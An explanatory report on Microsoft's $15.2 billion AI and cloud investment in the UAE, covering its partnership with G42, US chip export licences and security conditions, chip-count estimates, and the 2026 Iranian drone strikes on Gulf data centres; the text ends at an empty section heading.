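# Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in AI and cloud computing in the United Arab Emirates, 2023–2029

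## How Microsoft came to invest in the UAE, 2023 to mid-2025

Microsoft is investing $15.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) between 2023 and 2029, most of it in data centres that run artificial intelligence. Its main partner there is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that Microsoft describes as the UAE's sovereign AI company. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that G42 was founded in 2018 and that its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. G42 runs data centres in the Middle East and elsewhere, and developed Jais, an Arabic-language AI model, with partners.

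Microsoft and G42 could agree on most things between themselves, but they needed US government approval for the chips. Advanced AI chips designed in the US fall under US export controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may receive them. Much of the investment's history up to mid-2025 therefore concerns what the US government wanted from G42 before it would allow the chips to be exported.

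### Why the chips needed a licence

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits AI, and developers now train and run most AI models on them. The US company Nvidia dominates the GPU market, and its A100, H100 and H200 are successively more powerful. An export licence is the US government's permission to send a controlled item to a given country and recipient, often with conditions.

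BIS first restricted sales of such chips to China in October 2022, and the restrictions reached the Gulf in the summer of 2023. Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries* quotes a regulatory filing in which Nvidia disclosed that some A100 and H100 shipments to "some countries in the Middle East" now also needed a licence. Nvidia did not name the countries in the filing.

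In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to three groups of countries, with effect from 17 November 2023. One of these, Country Group D:4, covers countries that raise concerns about the spread of missile technology and includes the UAE (JD Supra, *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*). BIS said it wanted to prevent diversion, in which controlled chips, or access to them, pass to a country or user that US rules bar from having them. This could happen without smuggling if a Chinese company rented time on chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre. BIS had not settled how to address that problem in 2023, and in the same document it asked the public what further rules might be warranted for customers who develop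 large AI models on rented computing power.

The rule was fairly generous to the UAE on paper. BIS would presume approval unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, in which case it would presume denial. G42 was an Emirati company, so the presumption of approval applied, but its ties to China caused delays.

### G42 and China

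Microsoft and G42 were already doing business by then. ThePrint's *G42 teams up with Microsoft to explore acceleration of UAE’s digital transformation* reported that they had signed a memorandum of understanding, apparently in April 2023, on cloud services for the UAE's public sector and industry. In November 2023, G42 began moving its older public cloud systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

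That same month the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies were looking into G42. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had raised G42's cooperation with Chinese companies directly with Sheikh Tahnoon. Those companies included Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer under US sanctions. American officials feared that US technology could reach China through G42.

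On 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), made the fullest public case against G42 in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. He alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He also alleged that it had active relationships with Huawei and with the genetics company BGI, some of whose subsidiaries BIS had already blacklisted. He linked G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, to DarkMatter, an Emirati spyware maker, and to a network of companies in China. Gallagher named Microsoft among the US suppliers whose products were at risk of diversion to G42's Chinese affiliates, and warned that controls on Huawei would be less effective if it could use advanced hardware and cloud services through a partner like G42. He asked Commerce to consider adding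 G42 and thirteen subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements.

Gallagher cited press reports, published research and documents the committee said it had reviewed, so outsiders could check only part of his evidence. On 11 January, G42 denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its military industries.

By that time G42 had begun to cut its ties with China. In December 2023 Xiao told the *Financial Times* that the company would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, saying, "We cannot work with both sides" (also reported in Fortune, 2023). G42 promised to remove Huawei equipment from its systems, and news emerged in February 2024 that it had sold its holdings in Chinese companies. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reports that even Gallagher welcomed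 the sale.

Later reporting suggests that Washington steered these changes closely. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether the United States could trust Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 with its technology. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Gannon gradually became a channel through which Emirati officials learned what Washington expected. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, also based on that investigation, adds that Gannon quietly hinted when US intelligence found possible problems with G42's Chinese links, so that the Emiratis could deal with them. This can be read as patient diplomacy, but it also means that Gannon was helping G42 pass the assessment he had been sent to make.

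G42's ties to China remained in dispute. The Chinese holdings had left G42's books, but Bloomberg reported that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon had taken them over, which would leave him in charge of both the company and the holdings. In July 2024, two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives said that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to companies linked to China. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that G42 had given Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, and that US agencies had learned of this in 2022. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* relays the qualifications that it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use and that the transfer may have broken no law. If the report is right, some US officials knew well before Microsoft bought its stake that G42 technology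 had reached the Chinese military.

### The deal of April 2024

In mid-April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, joined G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure and run its AI applications there. The companies would also support a $1 billion fund for developers to build AI skills in the UAE and the wider region. In the announcement, Microsoft did not disclose the percentage of its stake or how much each company would pay into the fund.

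As GZERO Media described the deal, Microsoft let G42 sell its generative AI services, and in return G42 committed itself to Microsoft's cloud. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the UAE's biggest, already planned to move its data centre to Azure and use controls from Core42, G42's cloud and AI subsidiary, to keep its data in line with UAE law. Microsoft and G42 intended to sell together in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, and within weeks they announced a project in Kenya. The deal also helped G42's reputation somewhat. The Associated Press story *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (Fortune, 2024) recalled past allegations that G42 had links to a spyware phone app and might have gathered Americans' genetic material for China.

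Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called the deal a "positive development" in June 2024 because, as Lim reports, it pushed Huawei out. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes a wider argument behind this view. Experts in Washington saw the US lead in AI chips as a way to win over "swing states" that had not chosen between the United States and China. On this view, Abu Dhabi would buy from China if the United States refused to supply it. The argument has some force, but it depends on the UAE giving up Chinese technology rather than adding American technology to it, and G42's critics were not convinced that it would.

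### The assurance agreement

To address these doubts, Microsoft and G42 reached an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA) alongside the investment. The companies drafted it in consultation with both governments. Microsoft says it also consulted members and staff of Congress from both parties and changed the text in response to their suggestions. According to Microsoft, the agreement holds both companies to US standards or better in four areas.

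*Cybersecurity and physical security.* The most sensitive asset is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it answers. Anyone who copies the weights effectively has the model. *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) includes an interview that Smith gave Reuters in May 2024. Weights could not yet be encrypted while in use, and Smith thought that promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft was considering alternatives such as a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre for the chips and weights, with restricted entry. Microsoft was still only considering this a month after the deal, so the agreement presumably set a standard and left the engineering for later.

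*Export controls and technology transfer.* G42 must comply with US rules as they evolve, so later restrictions will apply to it without a new negotiation. The partners planned to proceed in two phases. In the first, Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology to G42. The second could include advanced chips and model weights, and needed the Commerce Department's approval. No US regulation at the time restricted the export of AI models, so the contract had to set the restrictions on weights. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) sets out a further policy that G42 adopted, which bars the company and its affiliates from doing business with anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List. That list combines the government's lists of parties under export restrictions and sanctions. Compliance with such a policy is easy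 to check, but the policy does not cover Chinese companies that the US government has not listed.

*Data protection and responsible AI.* G42 is adopting Microsoft's internal policies on the design and use of AI applications. These require security plans for training and deploying models, as well as "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft has published little about the agreement's data protection terms beyond the heading.

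Microsoft's agreement with G42 includes a "know your customer" rule like those used in banking. G42 must establish who is using Microsoft's technology and may not let Chinese firms train AI models with it. This is the part of the agreement that addresses the risk of restricted users gaining access to the technology by renting it. US regulators had proposed a similar rule but had not yet enacted it.

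The parties to the agreement are Microsoft and G42, though Microsoft's announcements do not name the people who signed for them. The companies largely supervise the agreement themselves. A joint compliance committee meets every quarter and the two teams review progress weekly, with what Microsoft calls support and oversight by both governments. Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly accepted outside compliance checks too, but neither Microsoft nor the press accounts of the CIA mission identify an outside auditor. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, without having to rely on the UAE's courts. It could also seize G42's assets in many countries. The safeguards were not public when Smith spoke to Reuters, and Microsoft's November 2025 account still summarizes them without giving the text.

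Although it is called "intergovernmental", the agreement binds two private companies, Microsoft and G42, rather than their governments. Each company gives security assurances to its home government, but the deal came with no direct agreement between the United States and the UAE on the transfer of sensitive technology. If G42 breaches the agreement, the right to penalise it belongs to Microsoft, which is also its shareholder and supplier and has a seat on its board. Microsoft would have good reason to protect its technology and its standing in Washington, but also good reason to settle a dispute quietly. The US government's main leverage was its power to refuse chip exports, which did not come from the agreement.

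### Congress objects, and the first licences arrive

Members of Congress wanted the government to use that power carefully. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that Congress had received no comprehensive briefing on the deal. On 10 July, he and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the Select Committee, wrote to Sullivan that a second phase would need "significantly more robust national security guard rails" than the first (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They noted that the UAE's president had recently been in Beijing and had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI, the technology the United States was considering sending to Abu Dhabi. They asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole US intelligence community, to examine G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and army before any technology,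 services or research went to the company.

The objection was more to the sequence than to the partnership. A day later, *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, conceded that the deal "could be very positive for America". But it warned of a back door to China, and the committee wanted the vetting to come first.

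Commerce approved a licence for Microsoft in September 2024, two months after the letter. The approval became public only in December, through Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which relied on unnamed sources; Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment. By this account the chips were to go to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft itself operated, and the licence came with conditions on who could enter the building and what the chips could do:

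- Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, people on the Entity List and people under Treasury sanctions.
- The restrictions covered anyone physically in China, the Chinese government, and staff of any organisation with its headquarters in China.
- No one from the embargoed countries could use the facility or its chips to train models.

The last condition used a licence to impose a restriction that BIS had only asked about in 2023, and it closed off the rental route, at least for training. Axios does not mention a similar ban on running finished models, which also takes computing power and has its own uses. The conditions were stronger than the assurance agreement in one respect, in that Microsoft answered directly to the US government.

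Microsoft later confirmed that it was one of the few companies to obtain licences for the UAE under Biden, and attributed this to its work on the required security conditions. The licences allowed it to accumulate A100, H100 and H200 chips in the country with the combined computing power of 21,500 A100s. In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a sovereign cloud, a system for running the emirate's government services under local control.

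### From the diffusion rule to the framework of May 2025

Case-by-case licensing was slow, and Smith had complained in September 2024 that companies needed "clarity and consistency" from Washington. In January 2025, the Biden administration responded with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the top tier could receive unlimited chips, those in the middle tier faced a cap, and "countries of concern" could receive none. The UAE was in the middle tier, so the number of chips it could receive was still limited despite its efforts to satisfy Washington about G42.

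President Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule, including the cap, on 13 May 2025, as Trump set out on a tour of the Gulf. News emerged the next day of a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites reporting that the change would let the UAE have three or four times as many chips as before. The partisan report also raises the possibility that Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced this and other decisions, but its evidence for that is mainly the order of events.

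Four fifths of the annual total, or 400,000 chips, would go to data centres and projects that US companies managed in the UAE, and Microsoft stood to gain from this share. The other 100,000 would go directly to G42. Under Biden, Microsoft had obtained chips for a building it ran itself, with G42 only indirectly involved, whereas the framework would make G42 a large direct buyer. Some US officials objected to this change. Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips*, again following the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that they were holding up the deal and demanding new terms because they were concerned that China could gain access to the technology.

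## What Microsoft announced in November 2025

Brad Smith announced the $15.2 billion figure in a Microsoft blog post on 3 November 2025, at the start of a week of energy and technology conferences in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. He broke down the total and disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved new chip licences for the company in September. Microsoft and G42 announced a data-centre expansion on 5 November, and Microsoft gave details of a training programme on 6 November.

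### The money

Smith divided the total into what Microsoft would have spent by the end of 2025 and what it would spend in the four years after that. The table gives his figures in billions of dollars. He qualified most of them with "more than" or "almost", so the sums and shares are approximate.

| | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in G42 | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 10% |
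| Capital spending | 4.6 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 66% |
| Running costs and cost of goods sold | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 24% |
| Total | 7.3 | 7.9 | 15.2 | 100% |

Microsoft had therefore already spent nearly half of the $15.2 billion, or would do so within two months. The new commitment was $7.9 billion over four years.

About two thirds of the total is capital spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Microsoft had been spending about $1.5 billion a year on these ($4.6 billion over three years), and planned to spend about $1.4 billion a year from 2026 to 2029. Smith dated the start of the initiative to roughly two and a half years before his post. If the spending also began then, in spring 2023, the earlier rate was closer to $1.7 billion. Either way, Microsoft planned to keep building at about the same pace or slightly more slowly. Running costs would rise from about $0.4 billion a year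 to $0.6 billion, as one would expect with more data centres to operate.

The sum is large by Microsoft's standards. Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) compares it with the company's pledges in countries such as Indonesia, France and the UK, which were usually $2–3 billion for infrastructure and training. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the $15.2 billion also includes a shareholding, day-to-day costs and three years of past spending. The $5.5 billion of future capital spending is a fairer figure to compare, and it is still about twice the usual amount.

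Smith stressed that this was "not money raised in the UAE" but money Microsoft was spending there. He is right about who pays, but much of the money will not stay in the country, since the most advanced chips come from Nvidia in the United States. Smith did not say how much of the capital spending goes on chips, or what he included in the cost of goods sold, the direct cost of providing services to customers. Companies normally include the yearly loss in value of their servers in that cost. If Microsoft did so here, the total counts some of the equipment twice, once when Microsoft bought it and again as it aged.

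### How many chips the licences cover

The September 2025 licences allowed Microsoft to ship GB300s, Nvidia's 2025 Grace Blackwell product, equivalent to 60,400 A100s. This raised the total from 21,500 A100 equivalents in the Biden years to 81,900, almost four times as many.

Smith did not give the number of GB300s or the method of conversion. The most likely method is the measure that BIS itself uses, total processing performance (TPP). BIS defined it in its rule of October 2023, published in the Federal Register (2023):

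TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of steps per second, where each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so the formula gives those operations less weight.

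If a chip's score varies with bit length, BIS uses the highest. BIS also disregards sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and can double the speed shown on a chip's data sheet. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) applies the measure in the same way. Microsoft probably had the TPP figure already, because companies applying for AI chip licences must state the total TPP of what they want to export, according to the August 2026 text of the regulations in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*.

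The calculation starts with the A100, which Nvidia lists at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, without sparsity. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same.

Nvidia publishes performance figures for a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs. On 4-bit numbers, the rack performs 1,080 quadrillion operations per second without sparsity, or 15,000 trillion per GPU. Multiplying that by the bit length, 4, gives a TPP of 60,000. On 16-bit numbers, Nvidia lists 360 quadrillion with sparsity, which is 180 quadrillion without it, or 2,500 trillion per GPU. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of 40,000.

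| Basis of comparison | TPP of one A100 | TPP of one GB300 GPU | A100s per GB300 GPU | GPUs in 60,400 A100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, as BIS requires | 4,992 | 60,000 | 12 | about 5,000 |
| 16-bit numbers only | 4,992 | 40,000 | 8 | about 7,500 |

About 5,000 GPUs is the better estimate because it follows the official definition. But the A100's data sheet has no comparable 4-bit figure, and Microsoft may have compared the two chips on the same kind of calculation, which would give about 7,500. Nvidia also combines two of these GPUs with one Grace processor, so the number of combined units would be half of either estimate.

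Several news reports misread the unit. *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press story in Fortune, puts Microsoft's shipments at "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", which is too high by a factor of 8 to 12. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft's capacity would reach the equivalent of 81,900 H100s instead of A100s. An H100 scores about three times as high as an A100, so this overstates the computing power roughly threefold.

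The number of older chips is harder to estimate because Smith did not say how many there were of each type. There would be about 21,500 if nearly all were A100s, and about 7,000 if nearly all were H100s or H200s. The September licences may therefore cover fewer chips than Microsoft already had in the country, while adding almost three times their computing power.

This was a modest shipment by industry standards. In October 2025 Microsoft announced a single cluster of more than 4,600 GB300 GPUs for OpenAI and described it as the first of many. The new licences for the whole UAE covered about as much as that one cluster, or perhaps 50% more. They amounted to only 1 to 1.5% of the 500,000 chips a year envisaged for the country under the May 2025 framework.

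### Who runs the chips, and for whom

Microsoft holds the licences and operates the chips. Smith wrote of GPUs in "our datacenters", and Microsoft pays for them, so G42 appears to be a partner and customer here rather than an owner. Customers reach the chips through Microsoft's cloud, where they can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft, as well as applications such as Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

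All of these involve running finished models, which is what most businesses and government offices want from a cloud provider. In *Microsoft ramps up $15.2b UAE investment to supercharge AI growth*, Varghese expects the systems to handle large-scale training too, but Smith did not claim this in his post. The difference between training and running models matters to US regulators, whose 2024 licence barred certain users from training models on Microsoft's UAE chips. Smith wrote that the 2025 licences rested on "updated and stringent technology safeguards", but did not say what these were or whether they dealt with training.

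### Was Microsoft first?

Smith also wrote that Microsoft was the first company to obtain licences for the UAE from the Trump administration, and Firstpost reports that he told the *Financial Times* something similar. But almost four weeks before his post, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that BIS had "recently issued" licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to American customers, including the cloud company Oracle.

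Both accounts can be true. Microsoft received its approval in September and Bloomberg published its report on 9 October US time, so Microsoft may have been ahead of Oracle by a few days or weeks. It may also have been one of the American customers Bloomberg referred to. But most of the several billion dollars must have been for other companies' licences, because dividing that sum among Microsoft's 5,000 to 7,500 GPUs would give about $400,000 or more per GPU, many times what such chips cost.

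In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a senior Microsoft executive later predicted that the company's licence would lead to similar approvals for other large US technology firms, and possibly for G42. This is puzzling because, if Bloomberg was right, Oracle already had one. G42 did not have one, and Middle East Eye, citing Bloomberg, reported that the first approvals included no chips for the company, whose direct access some US officials still opposed.

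The licences were tied to Emirati investment in the United States as well as to security. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025) reports that a US official told Bloomberg the licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. The Associated Press likewise linked the country's access to chips to its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects, more than twice its annual economic output. Smith did not mention the Emirati investments in his post. Microsoft's work on safeguards may well explain why it was among the first companies to receive licences, but the Emirati investments probably also influenced when the approvals came.

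### President Trump's remarks

The day before Smith's post, CBS broadcast an interview in which President Trump seemed to rule out exports of this kind. Norah O'Donnell asked whether he would let Nvidia sell its most advanced chips to China. He said he would not, and added that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States" (Rev, *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview*). CBS had recorded the interview on Friday, 31 October (Fortune, 2025), but Trump made similar comments about Nvidia's Blackwell chips to reporters on Air Force One that weekend. The GB300 is a Blackwell product, and his Commerce Department had approved its export to the UAE about a month earlier.

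The Associated Press wrote that Microsoft's licences appeared to contradict President Trump. They did if he meant American territory when he said "the United States". But according to the Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline, he said on the plane that only US customers should have the top Blackwell chips. Microsoft is a US customer wherever its data centres are, so its licences would be consistent with that statement.

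Events soon contradicted the second reading too. On 19 November the Commerce Department confirmed that it had approved computing power equal to 35,000 GB300s for G42 itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Trump's remarks are a poor guide to what his administration was doing, but they reminded Microsoft how much its plans depended on decisions that a president could reverse.

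### Training, research and demand

Microsoft had promised in November 2024 to teach AI skills to one million people in the UAE by the end of 2027. On 6 November 2025, it announced programmes for more than 250,000 students and education staff and more than 55,000 government employees. Most of the students and education staff would come through GEMS, the country's largest private school provider, which planned to train 10,000 teachers and 150,000 students.

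These programmes cover a little under a third of the target. Smith wrote that Microsoft was "well on our way" to meeting it, but did not say how many people had finished a course. The programmes also vary so much that reaching one million would give little indication of how much people had learned. Some government employees will earn a credential after specialised courses that Microsoft developed with G42, while the plans for almost 10,000 teachers and students in private schools consist of access to Copilot and other software.

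The research side is smaller. During 2025 Microsoft set up a Global Engineering Development Center in Abu Dhabi, whose engineers develop products and help organisations in the region use cloud services and AI. It also opened a branch of its AI for Good Lab there, which has worked with researchers to train language models for languages spoken in Malawi, Kenya and other African countries. Microsoft had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE at the time, including nearly 100 engineers. Smith also mentioned 45,000 professionals employed by 1,400 partner firms.

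Smith pointed to the number of people who already used AI to show that the UAE needed so much computing power. He wrote that 59.4% of the population used generative AI, the highest share in the world and just ahead of Singapore's 58.6%. The figure comes from Microsoft's own AI Diffusion Report, which measures the use of services that Microsoft sells. It also seems to cover only working-age adults, not the whole population, because Microsoft's training announcement three days later cited the same research to say that more than 40% of working-age adults did not yet use AI. The lead of 0.8 percentage points over Singapore is small for an estimate of this kind. Still, even a rough majority would mean a large market, and Smith concluded that Microsoft's difficulty in the UAE would be keeping pace with demand.

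### The expansion with Khazna

On 5 November, Microsoft and G42 announced that Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds and runs data centres, would deliver 200 megawatts of additional capacity. Operators usually measure a data centre's capacity by the electrical power it can supply, because power limits how many chips can run at once. In their joint press release, carried by Zawya, the companies describe the expansion as part of the $15.2 billion, so it does not add to the total.

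The chips Microsoft had just obtained would fill only a small part of the 200-megawatt expansion. *Reimagining AI at scale* (Waqar, 2025) gives the power demand of Microsoft's GB300 racks as up to about 136 kilowatts for 72 GPUs. At that rate, 5,000 GPUs need about 9.5 megawatts and 7,500 need about 14, before cooling, which is 5 to 7% of the expansion. The full 200 megawatts could power roughly 100,000 GPUs in such racks. Microsoft must have expected either many more chip approvals or a good deal of ordinary cloud business, which runs largely on servers without such chips.

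The arrangement also brings G42 closer to the hardware. Khazna, G42's colocation subsidiary, rents space and power in its data centres to customers who install their own machines, and the research firm SemiAnalysis describes Microsoft as G42's biggest customer. Microsoft would presumably own and operate the chips in the new facilities while Khazna looked after the buildings. The 2024 licence, by contrast, was for a facility that Microsoft operated itself, with strict conditions on who could enter. Microsoft has not published the terms that would apply in a Khazna building. It also has not said whether the rent would count as capital spending or as a running cost, which makes it harder to tell how much of the $5.5 billion is for construction.

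The companies do not appear to have named a site. Khazna has large campuses in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and G42 is also building a 5-gigawatt AI campus, 25 times the size of this expansion, with US partners.

According to Varghese, Microsoft and Khazna will add all 200 megawatts by the end of 2026, but the companies promised in their release only that the capacity would start coming online by then. A single working hall in December would therefore meet the schedule. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports that any of the capacity is running.

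## The Iran war and the risk to data centres in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, less than four months after Smith announced the new spending. Until then, the main argument over Microsoft's investment had been whether chips, or access to them, might pass from the UAE to China. The war raised the possibility that an enemy would destroy the chips.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

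Iran retaliated the next day. Before sunrise on 1 March, its drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Iran's Fars News Agency called the Bahrain attack deliberate. Fars said the aim was to identify the role such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

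Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that ride-hailing also failed and that the disruption lasted more than 24 hours. Amazon said the strikes had damaged its buildings structurally and interrupted their power, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage. Analysts believe this was the first time any country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres from the air. A month later the *Financial Times* reported that another strike had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain.

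On 15 September AWS told customers that it could not restore the data and other resources they had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Most customers had restarted their operations in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update in the coming months, but gave no reopening date.

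### Why spreading the data did not protect it

Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. AWS divides each region into several availability zones, each with one or more data centres and its own power and cooling. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one, but close enough to copy data between them almost instantly.

This works well when the zones fail independently. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But an attacker who can reach one zone can probably reach the others on the same night. The chance of losing all three is then much closer to the chance of a determined attack, and a fourth zone nearby would hardly reduce it. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* likewise concludes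 that zones offer limited protection when an attack destroys several sites in one region.

Bahrain is the clearer example, because the damage there affected more than one zone. In the UAE the design may have partly worked. AWS gave up only on what customers had stored in a single zone, so those with a second copy elsewhere in the country may still have had their data. But AWS was still trying to recover resources in the other damaged zones and services that run across the whole region.

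A copy of the data in another country would have been safer. AWS advised its customers to move their work outside the conflict area, which in RUSI's view challenges the idea that keeping data at home makes a country more secure. RUSI points to Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services under Russian attack, and to Estonia, which keeps copies of state data abroad in a "data embassy". But banks and government bodies often have to store sensitive data in their own country, which makes AWS's advice hard to follow for many of the customers with the most to lose.

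That is awkward for Microsoft, which promotes local storage as an advantage of its UAE data centres. It had planned to start processing eligible Copilot requests inside the country in early 2026, mainly for government, banking, energy and telecoms customers. In December, Amr Kamel, the managing director of Microsoft UAE, said that local capacity gave organisations more control over their data and made critical services more resilient (Dina (2026), in *Microsoft UAE chief on AI agents, Copilot data and GITEX 2026 demos*). Local services can keep running if an undersea cable is cut, but customers need a copy of their data elsewhere in case of an air attack.

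### Microsoft on the target lists

Iranian sources named Microsoft as a target at least twice. After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) considered legitimate targets, including the offices and infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Around the end of the month, Telegram channels linked to the IRGC named 18 companies, including Microsoft and G42. The Express Tribune's *Big Tech targets in Iran war* (2026), an Anadolu report, says the channels threatened retaliation for attacks on Iranian targets and told employees to leave their workplaces. The deadline was 8 pm Tehran time on 1 April.

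Microsoft had reason to take the list seriously, although it also included Boeing, Tesla and JP Morgan and so was not a precise guide to Iran's plans. RUSI suggests three motives for the attacks on Amazon: to harm the Gulf states and American technology companies, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. All three could apply to Microsoft, which shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Google and Oracle.

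There seem to be no reports that Iran hit a Microsoft site in the Gulf, or that the war caused an outage at one. Accounts of the attacks mention damage only to Amazon's data centres. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Microsoft has security reasons to say little about its sites. Smith said in September that Microsoft had helped local partners assess their digital resilience from the first week of the war, but he was describing its customers' problems rather than its own.

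Microsoft's most valuable equipment in the country could be quite concentrated. Its September 2025 licences probably cover 5,000 to 7,500 GPUs, which would fill only about 70 to 105 racks, few enough to fit in one hall. Microsoft does not appear to have said whether it has divided the GPUs between sites.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

G42's 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is a much larger target. Emirati leaders presented the plan during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The site covers 26 square kilometres and includes Stargate UAE, an estimated $30 billion project involving OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take 20% of the campus, or 1 gigawatt, which is five times the capacity of Microsoft's expansion with Khazna.

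On 3 April 2026 an IRGC brigadier general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed satellite images of the site. Small Wars Journal notes that the threat was conditional on the United States carrying out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. A ceasefire began within days but did not end the conflict. No attack on the campus seems to have followed.

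The war's effect on the building work is less clear. In early April The Express Tribune still gave 2026 as the year the complex would open, but that was the earlier schedule and does not show that work progressed during the war. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported, in *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), that OpenAI had still not signed a lease and that its deal appeared to have stalled. The *Journal* relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment.

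OpenAI might have delayed the lease for reasons other than the drones, such as price, financing or its own need for computing power. It is still in the Emirati market, having signed an AI agreement in November with G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. But it can sell AI services in the UAE without renting a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there.

Microsoft already has data centres in the UAE, a stake in G42 and government customers who want their data kept locally. It can also add capacity in smaller steps than OpenAI. OpenAI can wait more easily because it could put much of its computing elsewhere.

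### The pledge of September 2026

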